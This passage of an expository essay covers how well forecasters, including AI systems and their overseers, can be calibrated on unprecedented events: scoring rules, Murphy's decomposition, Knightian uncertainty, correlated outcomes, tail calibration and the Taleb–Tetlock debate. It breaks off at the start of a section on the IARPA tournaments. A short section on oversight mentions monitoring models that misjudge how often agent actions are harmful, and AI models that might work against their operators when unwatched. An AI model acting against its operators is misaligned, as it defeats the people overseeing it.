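# How well calibrated AI systems and their human overseers are on unprecedented events

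## What calibration is and what makes an event unprecedented

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on many days is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of those days. A forecaster can be a person, a statistical formula or a language model, which is an AI system that learns from text and can give a probability when asked. Meteorologists and psychologists have measured calibration in people for decades, and computer scientists now measure it in AI systems.

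Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Rain forecasts provide new ones every day, but unprecedented events, those with no close analogue in the record, provide almost none. Many of the questions that matter most in overseeing powerful AI systems concern such events. How far people can rely on an AI system's judgment, or their own, where no track record exists therefore depends partly on whether good calibration on familiar questions carries over to unfamiliar ones.

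### Calibration and discrimination

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave what is now the standard definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days on which they put the chance of rain close to 30%, and likewise for every other probability they state. Forecasters plot these proportions against the stated probabilities in a reliability diagram, also called a calibration curve. If the forecaster is calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal.

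Calibration also applies to ranges. Suppose a forecaster says with 75% confidence that tomorrow's high in Denver will be between 63 and 67°F, and makes many forecasts of this kind. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 75% of the ranges will contain the true value. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify, or ranges that are too narrow. Underconfidence is the reverse.

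A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. Dawid pointed out that someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a climate where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. The second lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

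Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be, by following a mechanical procedure that uses no knowledge of weather. Foster and Hart conclude from this that anyone testing for expertise should use a score that measures discrimination as well as calibration.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The best-known score of that kind comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by announcing whatever would earn a good score instead of what they believed. To prevent this, he squared the difference between the forecast and the outcome. For a yes-or-no question with stated probability p, the score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does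 not. The Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

(Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave figures twice as large as today's. The ten rain forecasts in the paper score 0.19 on the old scale and 0.095 on the new one.)

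Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to misreport beliefs. If a forecaster believes the true probability is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by announcing q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse one. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would get the best expected score by announcing 100%.

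*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a range of proper rules. The main alternative to Brier's is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, lower is better. The two scores differ on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen has a Brier score of 0.98 on that question, and one who gives 99.9% has 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9 (in natural logarithms), and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong has an infinite logarithmic score.

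The choice of scoring rule matters for rare disasters. If an event happens once in a thousand trials and a forecaster puts it at one in a hundred, the error raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by about 8% and the expected logarithmic score by about 85%. The Brier score can therefore make a tenfold error about a small risk look trivial. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

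### Taking the Brier score apart

A single number mixes calibration with discrimination, and with the difficulty of the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973, in what *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first breakdown of a score of this kind:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the terms, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group.

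- Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Some statisticians call it miscalibration.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, weighted in the same way. This is the measure of discrimination, and a high value is good.
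- Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus the overall share. It depends only on the questions.

Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chances of the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 20% chance. Forecaster B gives 30 of the events a 60% chance, and 15 of those happen. B gives the other 70 a 10% chance, and 5 of those happen.

A's score is 0.16, the average of twenty questions that contribute 0.64 each and eighty that contribute 0.04 each. A has a single group. Reliability is zero because the group's stated probability equals its frequency, and resolution is zero because that frequency is also the overall frequency.

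In B's 60% group, 15 events happen, adding 0.16 each, and 15 do not, adding 0.36 each. In the 10% group, 5 happen, adding 0.81 each, and 65 do not, adding 0.01 each. The sum is 12.5, so B's score, the average over all 100 events, is 0.125. Half of the events in the 60% group happen, as do about 7% of those in the 10% group. B's reliability term is therefore 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.071)², or about 0.004. The resolution term is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2)² + 0.7 × (0.071 − 0.2)², or about 0.039.

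| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.004 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.039 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.398 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.05 |

So B is slightly worse calibrated but much more useful. Suppose the 100 questions are pieces of computer code, the 20 events are serious bugs, and an inspector has time to read 30 pieces. Using B's forecasts, the inspector reads the 60% group and finds 15 of the 20 bugs. Using A's, the inspector can do no better than pick at random and would expect to find 6.

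The uncertainty row shows why Brier scores from different sets of questions are weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If the answer to only one question in a hundred was yes, someone could forecast 1% every time and get a Brier score of about 0.01 while knowing nothing about any particular case.

On a reliability diagram, A would be a single dot on the diagonal at 20%. B would be two dots, both a little below it. The distance from the diagonal shows miscalibration, and a long flat stretch shows poor discrimination, because the events then happen about equally often whether the forecaster gave them a low probability or a high one. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020)

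 sets out both rules for reading the plot.

Calibration error summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Computer scientists usually call it expected calibration error (ECE). B's gaps are 10 percentage points on 30 questions and about 3 on the other 70, which gives an ECE of 5 points. Squaring the gaps before averaging gives Murphy's reliability term again.

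Many machine-learning papers treat this number as the main result, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, shows how that can mislead. Resin re-examined seven image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) whose probabilities other researchers had adjusted to improve calibration. On a test with 100 classes, the adjustment with the lowest calibration error cut the miscalibration term by more than nine-tenths, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and reduced the share of pictures labelled correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%.

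Poor calibration can be corrected. If events that a forecaster puts at 70% have happened 40% of the time, a listener can read "70%" as "40%". Replacing B's 60% with 50% and 10% with 7% in this way lowers B's Brier score to 0.121. Relabelling doesn't help A, who gave every question the same probability. Zhu and Ebert, two weather-forecasting specialists, say that statistical correction can fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts can also be corrected as they come in, by replacing each one with the frequency observed when the forecaster gave the same probability before. But the correction requires past cases that resemble the present one.

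### Risk, uncertainty and probabilities without numbers

Economists were arguing about such cases well before Brier. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, began with two ways of arriving at a probability. One is to calculate it from first principles, as with a perfect die, whose odds can be found without throwing it. The other is to count past cases. Nobody can deduce the chance that a building will burn, but an insurer can tabulate how many buildings of a given type burned in past years. Similarly, a champagne maker who knows what proportion of bottles will burst can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour.

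Counting depends on grouping similar cases into what statisticians call a reference class. The frequency of an event within that class is its base rate. Knight gives an example of a badly chosen class. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States, but this doesn't show that the climate was healthy, because the general population includes infants and the old. Knight thought that no adequate class exists for many business hazards. He called measurable uncertainty "risk" and used "uncertainty" only for the kind that people cannot measure.

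John Maynard Keynes went further and held that some probabilities have no number. Keynes argued that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not. *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937) ranks examples by how uncertain they are in this sense. Roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about the most uncertain examples, which are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention.

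The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They replace Knight's pair of terms with resolvable and radical uncertainty. In King's summary, people can remove resolvable uncertainty by looking something up, or represent it with a known probability distribution. Uncertainty is radical when people understand an event's causes too poorly to know its probability, and past data give no useful guidance. Kay and King's standard example is COVID-19. People knew that pandemics were likely, but they didn't know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019. Kay and King think that attaching a probability to every possible future event creates spurious precision.

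The objection to made-up precision is fair, since "37%" can come from ten thousand cases or from a hunch. In Knight's urn example, one person knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The first person has to bet as if the chances were even, though that 50% rests on far less evidence than the 50% for a fair coin. Keynes conceded that practical people must likewise act as though they had a proper calculation behind them. If forecasters refuse to name a number, people still have to decide, and others have no forecast to check. Whether one-off events can have calibrated probabilities at all is a further question, which depends on what a score over many different events can establish.

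### Three grades of novelty

Keynes's scale suggests treating "unprecedented" as a matter of degree. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

- **Repeated events**, such as rain tomorrow. The same question comes up again and again under similar conditions, and the base rate is there for the counting.
- **One-off events with close analogues**, such as an election. This particular contest will happen once, but there have been many others, and forecasters can argue about which of them belong in the reference class.
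- **Events with no close analogue**, such as the first AI proof of a famous conjecture. Forecasters can look to looser comparisons, such as how long conjectures usually stay open or how fast AI systems have improved on easier problems, but each comparison may give a different answer.

The wording of a question can move it from one grade to another. There are close analogues for "a pandemic within twenty years" but hardly any for "a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019". A question's grade can also change as similar events occur. After the first AI proof of a famous conjecture, the next has a precedent, and after a dozen, forecasters can start to estimate a base rate.

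The grades are a reading aid. Most forecasting studies did not sort their questions this way, and a set about world politics may contain all three kinds. A good average score on such a set can come mostly from the familiar questions.

### What overseers have to judge

An overseer of an AI system is a person or another AI system that judges whether its output or conduct is acceptable. Some work for the companies that build AI models and test the models before release. Others work for government institutes or outside evaluation groups. An engineer who approves an AI agent's changes to a program is an overseer, and so is a doctor who decides whether to follow an AI system's diagnosis. AI models also do some of the judging, especially when there is too much output for people to read.

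AI systems and their overseers have to judge roughly three kinds of probability. The most ordinary is the probability that an answer is right. Overseers can often build up a record by checking a sample of answers, although it may be of little use for questions harder than any they can check.

Another is whether an agent's action is harmful, such as deleting files or sending a payment when its user didn't want it to. The overseer usually needs discrimination to decide which actions to check first, and calibration to decide when to stop checking. If missing a harmful action is a hundred times as bad as having to do a check, an action is worth checking whenever its chance of being harmful is above 1%. Suppose a monitoring model gives each action in a group a 0.5% chance of being harmful, when 3% of them are. An overseer who trusts this estimate will approve them all without checking, even if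 the model has ranked every action in the right order.

The hardest question is whether a new model is dangerous, for instance whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon or work against its operators when nobody was watching. Developers release few models compared with the number of answers those models give, and each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, so the earlier ones may not be a good guide to it. If overseers hold back a model because they judge it too dangerous, nobody learns what it would have done after release, so nobody can score the forecast.

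## What theory says a calibration score can show about one-off events

An event that can happen only once has no frequency for a forecast to match. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. Assad either loses it or keeps it, and neither result shows that 40% was right. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces this doubt about unique events back to John Stuart Mill and Keynes.

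Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* quotes a reply from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments. He proposes putting all the events that intelligent people call unique into one set and scoring people's forecasts across it. Tetlock says that the best forecasters are fairly well calibrated on hundreds of such questions, and infers that the events may not be so unique.

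A probability for a one-off event can be meaningful because a calibration score describes the forecaster's record over many questions. Dawid noted that measuring calibration requires neither repeated trials under constant conditions nor knowledge of the "true" probability of rain on a given day. A listener trusts the next forecast because of the forecaster's record.

The next question must then resemble the ones in the record. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that questions in the best-known tournaments had to resolve soon and concern events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Such a set leaves out very unlikely events and events that nobody thought to ask about. And if, as Tetlock infers, good scores show that the events in the set recur in some form, they don't show that anyone can forecast events that don't recur.

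### How calibration can carry over to new events

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives an account of when a record is a guide to new events. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, in which the forecaster reduces the situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably treated her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up how often such women fall ill. Doctors who used other features would have given her a different number.

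Höltgen calls forecasts calibrated on a set of events if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. The forecasts don't have to be equal. If ten forecasts add up to 3, three of the ten events should happen. This definition is looser than the usual one, and on a badly chosen set it can be useless. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of fifty events that don't happen and 10% to each of fifty that do. The probabilities add up to 50 and 50 events happen, so the forecasts count as calibrated on the full set. Forecasts therefore need to be calibrated on the sets that matter for a decision.

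Höltgen connects past and future with a standard result about drawing d forecasts at random from a large population. At most a share exp(−dε²/2) of the possible samples have an average error more than ε above the population's, and the same limit applies to samples more than ε below it. If the population's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average, at most about one in ten samples of 200 would show an error below 5 points, and at most one in 250 samples of 500 would. A good record on a few hundred questions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

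The result assumes that the scored questions are a fair sample of a population that also contains the new ones. Scoring more questions doesn't make this assumption more likely to hold. Ten thousand scored election forecasts would help us a lot in judging the forecaster's next election forecast, but perhaps not at all in judging a forecast of the first AI-designed pandemic.

Höltgen thinks the new case can differ from all the earlier ones. A weather simulation may never receive the same measurements twice, yet its forecasts can be calibrated because the relationship between the measurements and the weather stays the same. A forecaster facing an unprecedented event could likewise be calibrated if the causes at work were familiar and only their combination was new. But the past score cannot establish this, so someone has to argue for it from knowledge of the causes.

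### What forecasters can expect of their own calibration

Dawid proved that coherent forecasters who forecast one day at a time, and learn each outcome before making the next forecast, must give probability one to their own forecasts being calibrated in the long run. Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and never commit them to a combination of bets that is certain to lose. The result holds for any endless series of days that an examiner picks, as long as the examiner decides whether to include each day before seeing its outcome.

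The proof works because each forecast already accounts for everything that came before. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's high is equally likely to be above or below. To the forecaster, whether the high exceeds that temperature is like a new coin toss each day. If it does so on 80% of days for years, a coherent forecaster has to attribute this to extraordinary luck.

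Dawid found this conclusion disturbing, because no sensible person is so sure of their own calibration. He recommended that forecasters treat their beliefs as they would a statistical program and change them if the record is bad, even though doing so is incoherent. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. A person can be coherent while being certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one, even though they will soon be wrong.

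The theorem therefore describes what forecasters believe, and it gives no guarantee about the weather. Oakes (1985) made this vivid by letting the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If nature made it rain on 80% of the days that a forecaster put at 30%, and distorted every other forecast in a similar way, the forecaster would be miscalibrated forever. (The mechanical procedure of Foster and Vohra gets around this by choosing forecasts partly at random, so that nature cannot know in advance which number will come up.)

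The outcomes of unprecedented events usually arrive too late to help with the next forecast, if they arrive at all. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without such feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events if and only if they view the events as independent. Events are exchangeable if the forecaster would give the same probabilities after shuffling them, and independent if learning how some turned out would not change the probability of the rest.

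Suppose an expert makes 100 predictions about a new technology and gives each a 30% chance of coming true. The expert thinks the technology has an even chance of working well. If it does, each prediction has a 50% chance of coming true, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. These chances average 30%, so the forecasts are coherent. Yet the expert is almost certain that the share that comes true will be near 50% or 10%, not 30%. With feedback, the first few dozen outcomes would show whether the technology works well, and the expert would move the remaining forecasts to about 50% or 10%. Without feedback, the expert can't make this correction, so even a good forecaster can end up with a terrible calibration curve.

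Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that people unsure of their own calibration can never regard two events as independent. Even with quantities as unrelated as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, someone who learns that their first estimate was far too confident has a reason to doubt their second. Combined with Kadane and Lichtenstein's result, this means that people who admit they may be miscalibrated have no reason to expect good calibration on a set of questions they answer without feedback.

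*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) shows that correcting new forecasts with the forecaster's old calibration curve can produce numbers that break the laws of probability, even when the curve is accurate. Suppose that events a forecaster puts at 20% have happened 15% of the time. If the forecaster now gives 20% to each of five candidates, one of whom must win, the corrected probabilities add up to only 75%. More generally, if the correction depends only on the stated number, and the probabilities obey the laws of probability both before and after it, then the correction cannot change any of them.

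This doesn't rule out corrections that depend on the type of event, such as lowering the forecasts of someone who predicts rain too often. Corrections can also help when the original probabilities were incoherent, as people's often are. But Kadane and Fischhoff warn that the calibration curve depends on the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard quizzes, where they get about 60% right, and underconfident on easy ones, where they get about 80% right. A correction learned on easy questions would worsen overconfidence on hard ones.

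### Why correlated outcomes count for less

Correlation between outcomes also reduces what an outsider can learn from a score. Suppose n events each have the same chance of happening, and the correlation between any two of them is r. The share that happens then varies as much as it would for a smaller number of independent events:

Effective number of events = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent forecasts is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 9. If all 100 events had a 30% chance and were independent, the share that happened would usually fall between 21% and 39%. With the correlation, it could easily be as low as almost 0% or as high as about 60%. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. In the example of the new technology,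 the correlation is about 0.19, so the expert's 100 predictions are equivalent to about 5 independent ones.

Correlated outcomes can also put the wrong forecaster at the top of a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers forecasts made in September 2024 about US politics and economics in 2025, many of which depended on who would win the presidential election. In the extreme case, every answer is yes if one candidate wins and no if the other does. If the race is even, an honest forecaster says 50% throughout and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who forecasts as if one candidate were certain to win has a much worse expected score of 0.5, but half the time gets a perfect score of 0 and beats the honest forecaster.

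When researchers compare many AI models, some will score well because of a lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different dates for both the forecasts and the outcomes, so that no single election or pandemic affects every test.

Splitting a one-off event into many questions does not create more evidence either, because a single outcome settles them all. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is certain to be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one cardinal will be elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others. If one of the favourites wins, these forecasts are more useful but worse calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won although each was given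 10%.

### How slowly small probabilities can be tested

Even when questions are independent, checking small probabilities takes many of them. If an event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis if it gives the observed result, or a more extreme one, less than a 5% chance. To reject the hypothesis that the true rate is 3%, an examiner needs 0.97ⁿ to be below 0.05, which takes 99 questions with no event. If one event happens, the examiner needs 157 questions.

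| True rate to reject | Independent questions needed if no event happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A forecaster who gives 0.1% to each of 90 events, none of which happens, has a record that looks perfect but is also compatible with a true rate thirty times higher. An overseer who wants to stop checking a type of action once its chance of harm is below 1% needs 299 independent and comparable cases without harm. For a disaster that can happen at most once a year, the same test takes 299 years. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such events, and that even then there will have been only one run of history.

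A long stretch without a disaster is much weaker evidence that the risk is small when disasters are correlated, because they tend to come together and most periods have none. In a common statistical model of correlated yes-or-no outcomes (the beta-binomial), if each event has a 3% chance of happening and the correlation between events is 0.1, there is about a 50% chance that none of 99 events happens, compared with 5% if the events are independent.

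### Why the Brier score gives little weight to rare events

An average Brier score can hide how well someone forecasts rare events. A forecaster who always states an event's base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. Perfect forecasts would score 0, so b(1 − b) is also the most that anyone could improve on the base-rate forecast. It is 0.25 for events with a 50% base rate, 0.0475 for 5%, and about 0.001 for 0.1%.

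Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half with a 50% base rate and half with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions. Another knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the rest.

| | Score on the 50% questions | Score on the 5% questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate throughout | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
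| Perfect on rare events only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Somewhat better on the 50% questions only | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The forecaster with a modest edge on near coin-tosses easily gets a better average Brier score than the one who is better on rare events. If the rare events were catastrophes, most people would prefer the second forecaster. Anyone who selects AI models by their average Brier score on a mixed set of questions will favour models like the first.

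Reporting the scores on rare events separately would help, as would using the logarithmic score, which penalizes tenfold errors about small probabilities much more heavily. But the logarithmic score also magnifies grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly records that an event forecast at 0.1% happened, the forecaster's penalty on that question is 6.9 instead of 0.001. One automated system that Paleka and colleagues cite graded 1% to 5% of its questions wrongly. At that rate, most of the recorded "events" in a set of 0.1% questions could be grading errors.

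### Calibration in the tail

Many disasters are extreme values of something measurable, such as rainfall or the number of deaths in an epidemic. For these, a forecaster can give a probability for every possible amount, and the large, unlikely amounts make up the tail of the distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. If a forecaster changes the true distribution only above some very large amount, they can make the effect on the expected score as small as they like by raising that amount. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

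Their alternative is to test the tail by itself. The chance that rainfall exceeds a threshold t by more than x is the product of two factors:

P(rain > t + x) = P(rain > t) × P(rain > t + x, given that rain > t)

Tail calibration requires forecasts to get both the frequency and the severity of extreme events right as the threshold for "extreme" rises. If forecasters give an average chance of 1% to rainfall above 50 mm, it should exceed 50 mm on about 1% of days. On those days, the amount above 50 mm should fall in the lowest tenth of its predicted distribution about a tenth of the time, in the next tenth equally often, and so on.

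Both checks are necessary. A forecaster could predict exactly how bad floods are when they come but think floods are five times rarer than they are. Another could be right on average about how often floods come but forecast high risk on the wrong days, and then badly underestimate the floods that happen. Forecasts that pass the ordinary tests of calibration can still fail these two.

Allen and colleagues apply the method to European rainfall, which has plenty of data. If 100 weather stations record daily rainfall for ten years, rain heavy enough to fall at each station on only one day in a thousand will be recorded about 365 times, though not all of these cases are independent, because one storm can hit several stations. The method can't be used if no outcome has ever exceeded the threshold. An examiner can lower the threshold until there are enough cases, but then has to assume that the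 forecasts are equally good for more extreme outcomes. Tail calibration can therefore reveal poor forecasts of extreme versions of familiar events, but it is little help with unprecedented ones.

### Taleb and Tetlock on forecasts and losses

A forecaster can correctly predict how many events will happen and still misjudge their total cost. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 100 small faults, which would cost $1,000 each, and to each of 100 serious ones, which would cost $1 million each. The forecaster expects ten faults and a loss of about $5 million. If one small fault and nine serious ones occur, the forecaster is right about the number of faults, but the loss is about $9 million. Höltgen proves that people can predict their total gains and losses from forecasts that are calibrated separately on each group of events with equal stakes.

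Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks there is a more basic problem, because "a war" or "a market crash" has no standard size. His paper *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. The bet is rational if, for example, there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall. The market will probably go up, but the average change is a fall of 2.3%. A score for the trader's yes-or-no forecasts would therefore be of little use in judging whether the bets make money.

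The mathematical argument compares two quantities. One is the probability P that a loss X exceeds a threshold K. The other is the expected loss from such events, counting smaller losses as zero. The expected loss is

K × P(X > K) + the integral of P(X > x) from x = K to infinity

The first term treats every event above the threshold as if it were at the threshold. The second adds the loss beyond it. If the distribution has thin tails, as human heights do, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first as K rises. If it has fat tails, extreme values contribute much of the total and the second term stays large. For a power law, where P(X > x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), the expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the first term, which is 1.5 times for α = 3 and 7.7 times for α = 1.15. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

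In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) put the tail exponent α below 1 for both pandemics and wars. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true expectation is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the largest and least understood cases. They add that a distribution can become more skewed so that fewer events pass the threshold while the expected loss rises. Someone who tracked only the probability of passing it would think the danger had fallen. They conclude that skill at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss.

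That conclusion is too strong, because the second term in the formula cannot be negative, which makes K × P a minimum for the expected loss. A well-supported probability that a war will kill more than a million people is important information even if it gives no idea of how many more might die. Taleb's argument does show that a yes-or-no forecast can leave out most of the risk, and that even a perfect calibration record on such forecasts would not reveal the omission.

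Tetlock and colleagues answer that tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The US intelligence agencies that paid for them wanted better short-term forecasts, which needed questions with quick answers. They consider the two programmes complementary. Better forecasters give decision-makers more warnings of real threats for the same number of false alarms, and decision-makers choose how many false alarms to accept. In an illustration loosely based on tournament data, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise the alarm in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. Someone who fears catastrophe can choose a more sensitive alarm and still benefit from the better forecasters.

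Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb cannot do without probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous. Anyone who takes a pandemic seriously but dismisses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world has to judge the collider disaster less likely. Tetlock and colleagues think it is better to make such judgments openly and try to improve them.

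Taleb and colleagues reject the word "complementary" and deny that an earlier joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), supports it. In its abstract, Taleb and Tetlock wrote that yes-or-no questions capture real exposures poorly. Taleb and colleagues ask what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues prefer to ask what a US president would have done in late 2019 if early warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. The pandemic example is more persuasive, because a tenfold rise in probability means a tenfold rise in expected loss if the likely severity stays the same. But tournaments have not shown that forecasters can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance for such events.

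The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for extreme risks, and they see good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Neither side knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. Tetlock and colleagues mainly hope to use more frequent events as early warnings, such as small naval clashes that might lead to a war between the United States and China. Examiners can score forecasts of the clashes, but a good record on those doesn't show how well forecasters judge the separate question of whether a clash will lead to a major war.

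### Giving a range instead of a number

If the evidence doesn't support a single number, a forecaster could give a range, such as "between 1% and 10%". Theories of imprecise probability define the ends of such a range as prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the highest price at which the forecaster would certainly buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would certainly sell it. If the forecaster knows the odds exactly, the two prices are the same. In Knight's example of an urn with unknown proportions of red and black balls, a cautious person might refuse to trade at any price between $0 and $1. Their range would then be 0% to 100%, which distinguishes their ignorance about the urn from the 50% they would give to a fair coin.

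A range of probabilities is much harder to check than a range of temperatures. An examiner can see whether tomorrow's high falls between 63 and 67°F, but nobody ever observes the true probability of a one-off event. The examiner can only collect many forecasts of "1% to 10%" and see whether between 1% and 10% of the events happen. That test rewards vagueness, since a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" is certain to pass. The examiner should give some credit for narrower ranges, but then has to decide how much, and forecasters will adjust their ranges to suit.

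Proper scoring rules don't extend easily to ranges either. A person whose belief is a range has a range of expected scores for every possible answer, so they need a further principle to choose between answers. Suppose they choose the answer with the best worst-case expected score, and the examiner accepts only single numbers and applies the Brier score. If they believe the probability p is between 1% and 10% and give the answer a, their expected score is a² + p(1 − 2a). For any a below 50%, the worst case is p = 10%, and the best answer is therefore a = 10%. A person who was sure that the probability was exactly 10% would give the same answer, so the score can't distinguish them.

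Höltgen offers a weaker calibration criterion for imprecise predictions, which allows for risk-averse people but still needs a set of comparable events. Predicting a range of probabilities can also leave a decision open. If an overseer should check any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, a forecast of 2% to 10% clearly favors checking, and 0.1% to 0.5% clearly favors not checking. But the most honest forecast for a new kind of action may be 0.1% to 10%, and the overseer then has to decide how cautious to be.

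## Tournaments of human forecasters on world events

The largest record of forecasts about one-off events comes from four tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, organized them to find better ways of forecasting world politics. Typical questions were about elections, negotiations and leaders at risk of losing power. Each of these events could happen only once, but all closely resembled other events.

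### How the tournaments worked

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces the tournaments to a 2011 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' probabilities. IARPA paid five university groups to recruit forecasters, and each group submitted daily probabilities for the open questions. After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

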